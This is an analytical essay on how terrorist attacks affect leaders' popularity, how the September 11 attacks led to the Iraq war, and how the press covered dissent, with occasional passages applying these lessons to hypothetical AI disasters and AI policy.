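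A simple comparison of before and after is hard to trust here, because May had made an unpopular plan less severe on the day of the bombing. She abandoned part of a proposal to make elderly people pay more for their care, which opponents called the "dementia tax". Fortune (2017) reported that her retreat brought accusations of flip-flopping, and anyone interviewed after the attack had also had time to hear about it. The care plan might explain part of the apparent gender effect, since older voters had most to lose from it and tend to have more traditional views of women.

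Holman and colleagues also tested their theory on quarterly approval ratings from 66 countries. After international attacks with more than 15 deaths, male leaders gained 3.1 points. The estimate for women was 4.3 points lower, a net loss of about 1.2 points. Women were in charge in only nine of the quarters with an attack, and those quarters involved three leaders, Corazon Aquino of the Philippines, Margaret Thatcher and May.

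Jetter and Stockley (2023), in *On the Empirical Validity of "Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks"*, found coding errors in these data. After they fixed the errors, the difference between men and women narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and leaving out May's case had a similar effect. Holman and colleagues published a correction, but argued in their *Response to "On the Empirical Validity of 'Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks'"* that a strict threshold risks dismissing a real effect. That is a fair point, but three leaders are too few to settle the matter. The British survey no longer supports the claim of a slump, though May had no rally either.

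### Police cuts as a rival explanation

May was vulnerable on policing because the number of police officers in England and Wales fell by nearly 20,000 while she was home secretary. In 2015 she told officers who warned about the consequences to stop "crying wolf". Labour's manifesto promised 10,000 more police, and the New Statesman credits that promise with blunting the charge that Corbyn was soft on security. After three attackers killed eight people around London Bridge on 3 June, the argument about police numbers intensified, and Corbyn backed calls for May to resign over the cuts. Fortune reported that the attacks had brought close scrutiny of her record "rather than prompting voters to rally around May".

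Holman and colleagues tested whether the economy, Brexit or party loyalty could explain their result, but they did not test police cuts. They also report an experiment from 2012, when May was home secretary and the cuts had begun. British adults who read a mock news story about the threat of terrorism rated her seven points higher on a 100-point scale than those who did not, and other politicians gained about as much. Holman and colleagues take this as evidence that nothing about May personally put people off. We would also expect this result if police cuts mattered, because a warning about terrorism, unlike a real attack, gives people no failure to blame her for.

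The timing only partly fits the police explanation. All the parties suspended their campaigns for four days after the Manchester bombing, so May faced almost no criticism from her opponents. If Brody is right that rallies depend on a silent opposition, a rally should have appeared then, but none did. Some people may have thought of the police cuts without prompting, but they may equally have been thinking about social care, or have made up their minds about May in a campaign that was already going badly. The cuts are a plausible reason why the attack did not help her, but the evidence that they made her less popular is weak, because her ratings were falling at much the same rate before the bombing.

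People could support tougher policies without supporting May. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, used answers to an online voting guide that thousands of people were completing each day. Support for restrictive security measures rose after the London Bridge attack of 2017 and again after another in the same place in 2019. In 2023, Israelis similarly backed air strikes on Gaza without becoming more supportive of Netanyahu.

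### How unusual the American rally was

*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, by Godefroidt, is the most thorough summary of this research. She combined 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 participants, and converted their results into correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The average correlation between terrorism and rallying was 0.09, so terrorism accounted for less than 1 per cent (0.09 squared) of the differences in people's support for their leaders, institutions and nation. The correlations with hostility to outsiders and with conservative views were a little stronger, at about 0.13 each.

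Even the small average for rallies depends heavily on one country and one event.

| Studies of rally effects | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.090 |
| United States | 0.155 |
| Israel | 0.004 |
| Other countries | 0.053 |
| About September 11 | 0.224 |
| Not about September 11 | 0.061 |

Whether a study was about September 11 explained 32 per cent of the variation between papers. The true average may be lower still, because Godefroidt found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found a rally. Only seven of the 326 studies took place outside the West.

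Later research has filled some of these gaps, and most of it has found little effect. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, examined eight deadly attacks that happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in the affected countries. The average effect on trust in parliament, politicians, the police and the courts was indistinguishable from zero. Trust rose clearly after only one attack, the murders at the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015, and fell after the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011. Horiuchi and Johnson studied ten attacks in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Tanzania, all under male leaders, and found no rally in the following week.

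International confrontations do not reliably raise support for leaders either. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) examined 46 military disputes between states, using 34,118 interviews in 27 countries, and found that leaders lost support on average.

Americans do not always rally either. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. Donald Trump's average approval rating was 41 per cent just before the attack and 39 per cent on 7 April (Ramsay and Gallagher 2026, *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*). Ramsay and Gallagher caution that tariffs and violence by immigration officers were also affecting his ratings, but most polls about the war itself found more opponents than supporters from the first week. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Republicans but only 8 per cent of Democrats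 approved of the military action. Trump had as much room to gain as Carter had in 1979, but the people he needed to win over were firm opponents. A president who starts a war is in a different position from one whose country is attacked, so the case is weaker evidence of how Americans would react to another September 11.

### When people blame the leader

Prior responsibility matters most when voters can name a decision the leader took and connect it to the harm. Spaniards could point to Spain's part in the Iraq war, and Britons to cuts to police numbers. Neither needed proof that a different decision would have prevented the attack. In 2001 Americans had no comparably well-known decision to hold against Bush.

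But responsibility alone did not turn people against Blair. He too had joined the invasion of Iraq, and many Britons thought the war had made an attack more likely, yet his ratings rose after the 2005 bombings. One difference from Spain is that Britain's main opposition party had voted for the war, while the Spanish Socialists had opposed it. The Conservatives could hardly blame Blair for a decision they had supported. An opposition is much more likely to criticise a leader's decision if it did not support that decision itself. Manchester complicates this explanation, since a leader can fail to gain support even while opponents are silent.

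Spain is the only one of these cases in which the public found out within days that the government had given a false account, and the only one in which a government may have lost an election because of an attack. The error on Thursday morning was forgivable and did little damage by itself. Ministers got into trouble by sticking to their story after the van, the phone and the arrests pointed to other culprits. The public also learned the account was false before the vote, and the People's Party might have won if the election had been on Friday.

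### A government that declined to regulate AI

Suppose a government blocks a bill requiring independent tests of AI systems before power companies can use them. A year later, one of these systems malfunctions and leaves millions without electricity for a week in winter, and some die. The cases of Spain and Britain suggest that the government could not count on a rally. Its critics could cite the bill, the vote and perhaps a minister's speech dismissing the danger. The link between the blocked bill and the blackout would be more direct than the one between police numbers and the Manchester attack, because the tests would have been meant to catch this kind of failure.

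An opposition that had voted for the bill could then start criticising the government at once. One that had helped to block it, or had taken the same donations from the industry, would be in the position of the British Conservatives in 2005, and both parties would have a reason to direct attention to the company that built the system. Voters might also punish the government for blocking the AI bill even if the cause turned out to be a badly maintained transformer, and the next parliament might pass the bill without fixing the grid.

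Ministers under this pressure would be tempted to blame foreign hackers. In Spain, the police had evidence against the official story within hours, and because they were public servants, their findings soon leaked or had to be released. After an AI failure, most of the evidence would be in the computer logs of a private company, which might also prefer the public to suspect hackers. A false account could therefore last longer than Aznar's did, possibly past an election, and people who doubted it would have no evidence like the tape or telephone in the Madrid case. A government with a record to defend would be safer admitting in the first days that it does not know the cause and letting outside investigators see the logs.

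## How the response to September 11 reached Iraq

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the September 11 attacks. More than 70 per cent of Americans supported the war when it began, and about half believed that the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, had been personally involved in the attacks, although President Bush never publicly accused him of carrying them out. Bush's critics therefore had no such accusation to disprove. After the Madrid bombings, by contrast, the Spanish government openly accused the wrong group, and police evidence exposed the mistake within days.

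### The campaign to remove Saddam

Iraq had been an enemy of the United States since invading Kuwait in 1990. The United Nations imposed sanctions within days. After American-led forces drove Iraq out in 1991, the UN kept the sanctions in force and demanded that Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By the late 1990s some American conservatives had concluded that only a new government in Baghdad would solve the problem. According to the Clinton Library, William Kristol and Robert Kagan founded one of their main organisations, the Project for the New American Century, in 1997. Its *Letter to President Clinton on Iraq* (1998) called for "the removal of Saddam Hussein's regime from power". ABC News' *Were 1998 Memos a Blueprint for War?* names Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz among the group's supporters.

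Later in 1998 Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made regime change official American policy. The act funded Iraqi opposition groups but did not call for American military action. The National Security Archive's *The Iraq War* (2010) describes the campaigners' disappointment at how little followed.

When Bush took office in 2001, Cheney became vice-president, Rumsfeld defence secretary and Wolfowitz Rumsfeld's deputy. But they had rivals, such as Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who preferred better-targeted sanctions. In July Wolfowitz proposed an enclave in southern Iraq under a provisional government, which would later take over the country's oil fields. Powell thought the idea ludicrous. That summer General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, asked to plan more fully for military action in Iraq. Franks told the 9/11 Commission (2004), which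 investigated the attacks, that Bush refused because he thought the time was not right.

### From Afghanistan to Iraq

On the afternoon of September 11, Rumsfeld's instinct was to attack Saddam as well as Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Bush also wondered whether Iraq was responsible. A week later, the White House counterterrorism office reported that it had found no "compelling case" that Iraq was responsible, and that bin Laden resented Saddam's secular government. On September 21, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told Bush and his senior officials much the same.

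Wolfowitz was not persuaded. In a memo on 17 September he argued that even a 10 per cent chance of Saddam's involvement would justify giving top priority to eliminating the threat, and he thought the chance was far higher. With a threshold that low, a lack of evidence is hardly an objection. Powell told the commission that Wolfowitz had always wanted to deal with Iraq and was "using this event as a way to deal with the Iraq problem".

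At first Bush put Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda was based, ahead of Iraq. On 20 September he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that Iraq was not the immediate problem. But that same day he told Congress that the war on terror "begins with al Qaeda, but it does not end there". The Carnegie Council calls the war on terror a "floating signifier", a label that politicians could attach to almost any policy. The attacks seemed to confirm the campaigners' general view that waiting for an enemy to act was too dangerous, though they proved nothing about Iraq. They also effectively ended Powell's sanctions policy, according to the National Security Archive.

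On 21 November, eight days after the Taliban fled Kabul, Bush told Rumsfeld to update the plans for war with Iraq and keep the work secret. Rumsfeld met Franks six days later with notes headed "Focus on WMD". They listed possible grounds for starting a war, including an Iraqi move against the Kurds, a newly discovered link to September 11 or to that autumn's anthrax attacks, and a dispute over weapons inspections. The list shows officials choosing a target before they had settled on a reason, but it does not alone show that Bush had decided to invade, because military planners often consider several ways a war might start. Inkstick's *The Iraq War Wasn't Simply a Mistake* argues that the administration never held a meeting or wrote an options paper to weigh whether invading was a good idea.

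### Intelligence that outsiders could not check

In 2001 American officials learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 aluminium tubes. A CIA analyst who was not a nuclear specialist became convinced that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory replied that the tubes' diameter differed by 50 per cent from that of a centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. The Energy Department pointed out that Iraq had used very similar tubes in conventional rocket launchers. The analyst then suggested that the tubes matched a German design from the 1950s, but the designer told him they were not even close.

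The CIA nevertheless sent senior officials at least nine reports presenting the tubes as proof of a revived nuclear programme. Analysts at the Energy and State Departments did not see these reports and assumed the claim had been dropped. In September 2002 the White House leaked the claim to the *New York Times*. The same day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud".

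People outside the administration had little basis for challenging this. War and Decision's *Risks of Action and Inaction* records that in October Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, told the Senate that according to the CIA "all U.S. intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". Kerry was relying on a summary of secret work, and readers of the summary alone could not tell how strongly the specialists had disputed the claim about the tubes. After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

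### How the speeches joined Iraq to September 11

In *Shaping Public Opinion*, the political scientists Gershkoff and Kushner (2005) argue that Americans supported the Iraq war mainly because Bush presented it as a continuation of the response to September 11. They collected his speeches on terrorism or Iraq from the day of the attacks to 1 May 2003. They built one index by counting the words "Iraq" and "Saddam Hussein", and another by counting words such as "terror", "Taliban" and "al Qaeda". From September 2002, when Bush began making the case for war, the two indices rose and fell together.

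Of the 13 speeches from September 2002 onwards, 12 mentioned terror and Iraq in the same paragraph, and 10 in the same sentence. Seven mentioned September 11 and Iraq in the same paragraph. In January 2003, for example, Bush asked Americans to imagine the 19 hijackers with other weapons, "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". He was describing a possible future attack, but the line left listeners picturing Saddam and the hijackers on the same side.

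Newspaper readers rarely saw a competing account. Gershkoff and Kushner examined 35 front-page *New York Times* stories about the speeches. Of these, 30 quoted a member of the administration, only 12 quoted a Democrat, and few questioned whether Iraq belonged in the war on terror.

From late August 2002 until the invasion, support for the war never fell below 55 per cent in ABC News/*Washington Post* polls, even though 55 per cent of Americans expected a long war and 62 per cent thought it would increase the short-term risk of terrorism at home. Nine per cent said Bush's January speech had turned them in favour of war, and 10 per cent said the same of Powell's February speech at the United Nations, which set out the alleged links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Among people interviewed both before and after Powell spoke, the share who thought the government had shown enough evidence of a link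 rose from 38 to 68 per cent.

Gershkoff and Kushner accept that patriotism added to support for the war, but they attribute only a jump of about 9 points in March 2003 to a rally. Support was already high in October 2002, without the sharp, dramatic event that Mueller thought a rally required. By that December, fewer than half of Americans approved of Bush's handling of the economy, so they were not simply backing whatever he did.

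Gershkoff and Kushner make a stronger case against patriotism as the explanation for public support than they do for the speeches. Their chart of support begins in September 2002, the same month as the campaign for war, so it cannot show that support had been lower before. People who say a speech changed their minds may also be mistaken about why. Gershkoff and Kushner play down WMD as a reason for support because 82 per cent of Americans said they would support the war whether or not anyone found such weapons. But people who were sure that Saddam had hidden the weapons could have given the same answer.

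### What Americans believed about Saddam

In August 2003, 69 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought it likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in September 11 (Associated Press, *69% of Americans Believe Saddam Linked to 9/11*, 2003). The following month, Rumsfeld and Rice said they had no evidence that he had played a direct part (Los Angeles Times, *No Proof Linking 9/11 to Hussein, Officials Say*).

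The figure is famous, but other polls gave very different results depending on the question.

| Date | What pollsters asked | Share who linked Saddam or Iraq to the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Days after the attacks | Whether Saddam might have been involved, with fixed answers | Up to 80% |
| February 2003 | What connection Iraq had, with several possible answers | About 20% (directly involved) |
| March 2003 | Whether Saddam was personally involved | 51% |
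| August 2003 | How likely it was that Saddam was personally involved | 69% |

Scott Althaus and Devon Largio examined every public poll they could find on whether Americans suspected Saddam of involvement in the attacks. They concluded that suspicion was widespread from the first days and then declined, according to the University of Illinois' *Polls, not Bush Administration, helped shape Americans' bias against Saddam*. But when early pollsters let people name a culprit themselves, most named bin Laden. Nearly seven months before the attacks, 73 per cent of respondents thought Saddam was likely to organise terrorism against American targets in revenge for air strikes on Iraq.

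Bush's speeches more likely gave people a reason to act on their suspicion of Saddam than created it. In March 2003, Gallup found almost the same share believing that Saddam was personally involved in the attacks as it had in August 2002, although Bush had spent most of the time in between arguing for war. Powell's speech may have had more effect on beliefs, but it persuaded people of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which is a weaker claim than that Saddam helped to carry out the attacks.

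### Crisis exploitation

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009), in *Crisis exploitation*, explain more generally how politicians use such events. After a crisis, office-holders and their critics compete to define what happened in ways that protect their positions and advance their policies. They argue over how serious the event is, with some calling it an unlucky incident and others seeing a threat to defend against or an opportunity for change. They also argue over who is to blame and which policies should change.

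The three researchers compared 15 cases to find out what decides these contests. Leaders seemed more likely to escape damage if the cause lay outside their control and if experts rather than politicians ran the main inquiry, and less likely if they had been in office for a long time. Bush was still new to office in September 2001, whereas Aznar had governed Spain for almost eight years by the time of the Madrid bombings. Fifteen cases are too few to say how much each factor matters. A crisis often leads to no reform, and Boin and 't Hart (2022) argue in *From Crisis to Reform?* that the chances of change depend partly on whether someone gets a single interpretation accepted.

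Almost nobody disputed how serious September 11 was, and most people blamed al-Qaeda. The administration then extended the blame to any government that might arm terrorists in future, which let it include Iraq without showing that Iraq had helped the hijackers. Leaders can exploit a crisis in this sense without acting in bad faith. Bush told his advisers on 17 September 2001 that he believed Iraq was involved, and he may well have continued to believe it.

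### Were oil and earlier plans the real cause?

Wolfowitz's enclave scheme involved Iraq's oil fields, and so did the contingency plans Bush ordered six days after September 11. Many critics of the war think the attacks were only a pretext for seizing that oil or carrying out an existing plan. Duffield (2012), in *Oil and the Decision to Invade Iraq*, found no compelling evidence in documents or memoirs that oil was prominent in the decision-makers' thinking, but he still finds it hard to imagine the invasion without oil, because it was why the United States cared so much about the Persian Gulf. Jacobin's *The Iraq War Was Not About Oil* (2026), a left-wing critique of American power, argues that the main aim was to project that power in the Middle East and beyond.

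*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into a security school, which thinks Bush mainly feared that Iraq's weapons would reach terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks he wanted to preserve American dominance.

Oil and hegemony may explain why Iraq was a target, but not the timing. Iraq had as much oil in 2000 as in 2003, and the United States had wanted to dominate the region for decades. The earlier plans are a better objection. Bush asked the Pentagon to look at military options for Iraq within weeks of taking office, so a confrontation might have come eventually. But in the summer of 2001 he was still refusing to expand those plans, and his government had not settled on an invasion. After the attacks, the campaigners' goal stayed the same, but the president and most of the public became willing to support a war.

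### A precedent for AI policy

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks something similar could happen after an AI catastrophe that killed thousands of people but did not threaten humanity's survival. He says he is not an expert on the Iraq war, but he thinks the people who wanted to overthrow hostile governments were one faction among several until September 11 made their outlook dominant. The public had not been demanding an invasion of Iraq, so the choice of target came from elites.

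Shlegeris therefore expects that an AI catastrophe could make it politically possible to adopt measures that seem extreme and do not directly address what happened. For example, if criminals used AI to do enormous damage, power might shift to people whose main fear is that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves and take control from humans. That faction might then choose bad policies or carry them out terribly.

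The comparison is useful, but we can't use it to predict which faction would win. In 2001 the campaigners already ran the Pentagon, and the public already distrusted Saddam. Suppose criminals used an AI model to cripple a country's payment system. People worried about an AI takeover would want to stop companies training more powerful models. Others would want to ban Chinese models, or to help domestic companies build better defences faster. Each group could say the attack had proved it right, and the one with allies in the relevant government posts would have an advantage.

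A remedy only loosely connected to the event can still be justified, since the event may warn of a greater danger. The case for invading Iraq failed because its specific claims about weapons and terrorist links were wrong. Limits on training powerful AI would likewise need evidence that the training was dangerous, whatever criminals had done with an older model. If that evidence came from secret tests inside companies or intelligence agencies, legislators would be in much the same position as Kerry.

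### Deaths on the road

Ordinary people can overreact without politicians leading them. After September 11 many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is more dangerous. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimates that the switch to driving caused 1,595 extra road deaths within a year, six times the 256 people killed aboard the hijacked aircraft. Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in each month from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for the same month in the previous five years, allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys. Both traffic and fatal crashes returned to normal after about a year.

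The estimate set off a long dispute, which Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) describe in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. Gigerenzer's earlier study of the first three months had relied on a 2.9 per cent rise in driving, but Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, pointed out that driving had grown by about that much in an average year since 1970. They found no significant national increase in deaths, but they did find an increase in the Northeast, which they attributed to stress making people drive badly.

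Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per person rose by 27.2 miles on the year before, compared with a usual rise of 9.9 miles. Traffic deaths increased most in the states where driving increased most, not in those closest to New York. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for trends and weather and estimated up to 2,300 additional traffic deaths. The state figures make it likely that avoiding planes did kill people, but the number is uncertain.

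In other countries, the effect depended on what other transport people could use. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months after the Madrid bombings, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the 2005 bombings in London, Ayton and his colleagues found that underground journeys fell 7.1 per cent below the expected level while cycling rose 10.6 per cent above it. They estimated that 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured in the second half of the year.

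Some people would probably stop using AI after a disaster, and the result would depend on what they used instead. If a hospital switched off a system that helped find tumours, and its doctors then missed more of them, patients could die because of the precaution. Those deaths would be much harder to notice than the disaster.

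## Who spoke against the Iraq war and who was heard

Many Americans doubted the case for invading Iraq before the war began. Some kept their doubts to themselves, while others spoke out but news organisations gave them little room or audiences did not believe them. Fear of isolation may explain why some sceptics said nothing, but it cannot explain why an editor would put a sceptic's argument on page 13.

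### The people who spoke

In October 2002 Congress authorised Bush to use force against Iraq, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Most House Democrats, 126 of them, voted no, including Barbara Lee, who had voted alone against military force a year earlier. But the Democratic leaders in both chambers, Dick Gephardt and Tom Daschle, voted yes, as did most Democratic senators. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, voted no partly because he thought terrorist groups such as Hezbollah were a more urgent danger.

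Two weeks before the vote, 33 scholars of international relations published *War with Iraq Is Not in America's National Interest* (2002) as an advertisement in the *New York Times*. The Minnesota Daily reported that the advertisement cost $30,000 and that its main authors were John Mearsheimer, Stephen Walt and Shibley Telhami. The scholars accepted that war is sometimes necessary and called Saddam Hussein a tyrant, but they wanted the United States to contain Iraq and to invade only if Iraq threatened to attack America or its allies. They argued that a war would divert resources from the campaign against al-Qaeda and increase anti-Americanism. The *Times* later published an article by Mearsheimer and Walt without charge. In February 2003, Mearsheimer sent the advertisement to Bush with a letter.

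Some reporters were sceptical too. Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel worked in the Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, which owned about 30 newspapers. From September 2002 they reported that intelligence, military and diplomatic staff below the top ranks had doubts about the evidence against Iraq. Nieman Reports' *21st Century Muckrakers* describes the press as having done a "horrible job" and singles out the bureau as an exception. But Knight Ridder had no newspaper in Washington or New York, so many of the officials and editors who shaped the national debate did not see its stories.

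In February 2003 millions of people around the world marched against the war, including hundreds of thousands in New York. That month Robert Byrd, an 85-year-old Democratic senator, told his colleagues that their chamber was "ominously, dreadfully silent" (Hayes and Guardino 2013, *Byrd Gets No Word*). John Judis, then a writer at *The New Republic*, also found little opposition to the war in political Washington. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), he recalls that he was usually the only vocal dissenter when the magazine's editors called for a "muscular" foreign policy, and that the only people who agreed with him were three women on the staff.

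### Why news follows officials

In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*. It holds that journalists at leading news organisations adjust the range of views in their news and editorials to the range that officials express in mainstream government debate. Officials with enough power to affect the outcome count most. People outside government get a respectful hearing mainly when they repeat what some officials are already saying. If they get into the news by marching or breaking the law, the coverage tends to be unfavourable.

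This can happen even when reporters are neither biased nor cowardly. Following officials is quick, and it is easy to defend because voters elected many of them. Bennett once challenged the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw about how little coverage El Salvador was getting. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress had stopped talking about it.

Bennett tested the idea on Ronald Reagan's attempts to fund the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. A majority in the House resisted for three years. In the spring of 1986, the White House and paid advertisements accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and the House gave in.

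Bennett examined 2,148 *New York Times* news articles and editorials about Nicaragua from January 1983 to October 1986 and recorded who expressed an opinion on US policy. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from American officials and government bodies and 139 from Americans outside government. Across 17 periods, opposition on the opinion pages rose and fell with the congressional opposition reported in the paper, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76 depending on the measure. During the pressure campaign, congressional critics' share of all opinions in the paper fell from 19 to 5 per cent, and opposition on the opinion pages fell to the low end of its previous range. Polls had shown that almost 60 per cent of the public opposed the policy.

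Bennett studied one newspaper's coverage of one issue. He also measured opposition in Congress by what the *Times* printed about it, so both of his figures would have fallen together if its editors had lost interest in critics. Still, editors who were following public opinion would have given critics more space in 1986, not less.

Iraq is a harder case for the theory than it looks, because almost a third of the House members who voted, and nearly a quarter of the Senate, opposed the war resolution. If journalists gave each view space in proportion to its share of the votes, opponents of the war should have been easy to find on the evening news. *When the Press Fails* (Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston, 2007) argues that power mattered more than numbers, because reporters focused on whether anyone could stop Bush, and nobody in Washington could after October 2002.

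In August 2002 the White House set up a group to promote the war. Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, explained why the campaign waited until September by saying that "you don't introduce new products in August". Journalists knew about the campaign and reported it, but they mostly covered how well it was working. This version of indexing, based on which officials had power, fits the facts better than one based on counting votes. But it is harder to disprove, because researchers can decide afterwards who had power.

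### What television viewers heard

*Whose Views Made the News?* (Hayes and Guardino, 2010) examined all 1,434 Iraq stories on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news in the eight months before the invasion. Bush administration officials were the most frequently quoted sources. Anti-war groups and Democratic opponents were rarely heard, and the coverage as a whole favoured war.

An earlier draft, covering 908 stories on ABC and CBS, seems to contradict that conclusion. It found that 34 per cent of quotations supported the war, 35 per cent were neutral and 30 per cent opposed it, according to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*. But Saddam Hussein and his officials supplied 40 per cent of the anti-war quotations. Other foreign sources, including French leaders, supplied 17 per cent and United Nations officials 8 per cent, so at most about a third came from Americans. Viewers who heard both sides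 every night could still have concluded that the argument was between America and its enemies.

In the draft quoted in Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008), Hayes and Guardino guessed that such messengers would convince few Americans. Their later work suggested that some foreign critics were more persuasive. By the time of the invasion, more than 90 per cent of Republicans supported it, but in many polls fewer than half of Democrats did. In *Influence from Abroad*, Hayes and Guardino call this the widest party gap at the start of any major modern American war. The gap is puzzling because ordinary Democrats and Republicans usually divide only after their leaders have divided in public.

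*The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion* (Hayes and Guardino, 2011) compared news coverage with opinion polls. It used nine surveys with more than 5,700 respondents, according to Ithaca College's *Matt Guardino, Lecturer in the Department of Politics, Publishes Article on Media*. Democrats and independents responded to foreign criticism of the war, especially if they followed politics closely. The National Interest's *Foreign Influence in the News?* reports that this criticism lowered support for military action by an estimated nine percentage points.

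The estimate could be too high. Democrats who disliked Bush would have distrusted his war without hearing from foreign critics, and people who follow politics closely also hear arguments that never reach the evening news. The National Interest adds that foreign critics were only making the case that Democrats in Congress were afraid to make in the weeks before an election. If those Democrats had spoken up, foreign critics would probably have mattered much less.

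The findings complicate the indexing theory. When politicians in Washington agree, journalists still want conflict in their stories, so they look for it abroad. Hayes and Guardino cite earlier studies that found the same habit in coverage of American confrontations with Libya in the 1980s and of the invasions of Grenada and Panama.

If both parties backed the same response to an AI disaster in the United States, viewers might hear most of the criticism from European regulators and Chinese officials. Some Americans would find the Europeans persuasive. But if people suspected China of causing the disaster, an American scientist who happened to agree with Beijing would be in a difficult position.

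### Decisions inside newsrooms

On 25 February 2003, three weeks before the invasion, the cable channel MSNBC cancelled Phil Donahue's talk show. Donahue opposed the war and invited guests who did too. The channel blamed poor ratings. The show was far behind its rival on Fox News, but it was MSNBC's most-watched programme. An internal report for NBC, which leaked soon afterwards, had warned that Donahue would be "a difficult public face for NBC in a time of war" and that his show could become a home for anti-war opinion while competitors waved the flag.

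Ratings and politics may both have mattered, since a channel is more likely to put up with a controversial host whose show is a hit. But executives who feared that a pro-war audience would not tolerate doubts were partly mistaken. In a CBS News poll on 24 and 25 February, 64 per cent of Americans said the United States should wait for United Nations approval, and only 31 per cent thought Iraq was so dangerous that it had to act now. *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* also reports that 62 per cent wanted to give the weapons inspectors more time. Many of these people would still have supported an invasion once it began, and polls that simply asked about going to war found majorities in favour.

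In May 2004 the editors of the *New York Times* published a note, quoted by Bennett and colleagues, criticising their own coverage. They wrote that some of it "was not as rigorous as it should have been". They said the paper had tended to display articles with dire claims about Iraq prominently and had sometimes buried later articles that questioned them.

Their clearest example was the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes. The *Times* put it at the top of its front page on 8 September 2002, in a 3,600-word article that first hinted at doubt after 1,700 words. Five days later its reporters learned that the intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes, and the paper mentioned this deep in an article on page A13. When the International Atomic Energy Agency challenged the claim in January 2003, the story ran on page A10. Specialists at the Energy Department had voiced doubts, and the *Times*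 had printed some of them, but readers were much less likely to see these than the original claim.

The writer in Nieman Reports thinks the war might have happened even if the press had performed with exceptional skill. Front-page doubts about the tubes would have had a better chance of changing something in September, before members of Congress made up their minds, than in January, when Congress had already voted and Bush did not need another vote.

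### Testing the spiral of silence

Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts that people will say less about a view they hold if journalists under-report it. Researchers could look for this during the Gulf War of 1991. In the months before the war, polls showed a closely divided public while news reports described a growing consensus. During the war, Eveland, McLeod and Signorielli (1995), in *Actual and Perceived U.S. Public Opinion*, asked 292 residents of one Delaware county about their own support for it and the support they perceived among others. They found that the strong consensus described in the mainstream media did not exist there.

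A spiral of silence would start with a false impression of consensus, but that impression does not prove that anyone fell silent. The national polls are ambiguous too. Support for using force jumped when the bombing began on 16 January 1991 and stayed high until July. A jump that sudden looks like a rally, because a spiral takes time to develop as people notice that others have gone quiet. Silence among opponents might help explain why support then lasted for months.

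Hampton, Rainie and colleagues (2014) studied silence more directly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much phone and email data the American government was collecting. That summer the researchers asked 1,801 American adults where they would be willing to discuss it. According to The World's *Social media users censored how they truly felt about Snowden's NSA leaks* (2016), 86 per cent said they would do so in person, but only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it on those sites.

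In a Pew Research Center survey, 14 per cent of people would not discuss Edward Snowden in person, and only 0.3 per cent of that group would post about him on social media. People who thought their co-workers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation at work. Facebook users were also more willing to share their views if they thought their followers agreed.

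Those differences are large, but the subject was unusual. People who had just learned that the government was watching the internet had a good reason not to post about it, whatever their friends thought. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do, and someone who says they would speak up at work may not.

Two meta-analyses found much weaker effects. Carroll Glynn and colleagues combined 17 surveys in 1997 and found a correlation of about 0.05 between believing that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. Jörg Matthes and colleagues, in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10.

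Even the higher correlation, 0.10, is small, because it means perceived support accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's willingness to speak. Suppose half the people in a study feel that others agree with them, half do not, and half of the whole group would speak up. Then 55 per cent of those who feel supported would speak, against 45 per cent of those who don't, so most people who feel outnumbered would behave much as they would have anyway.

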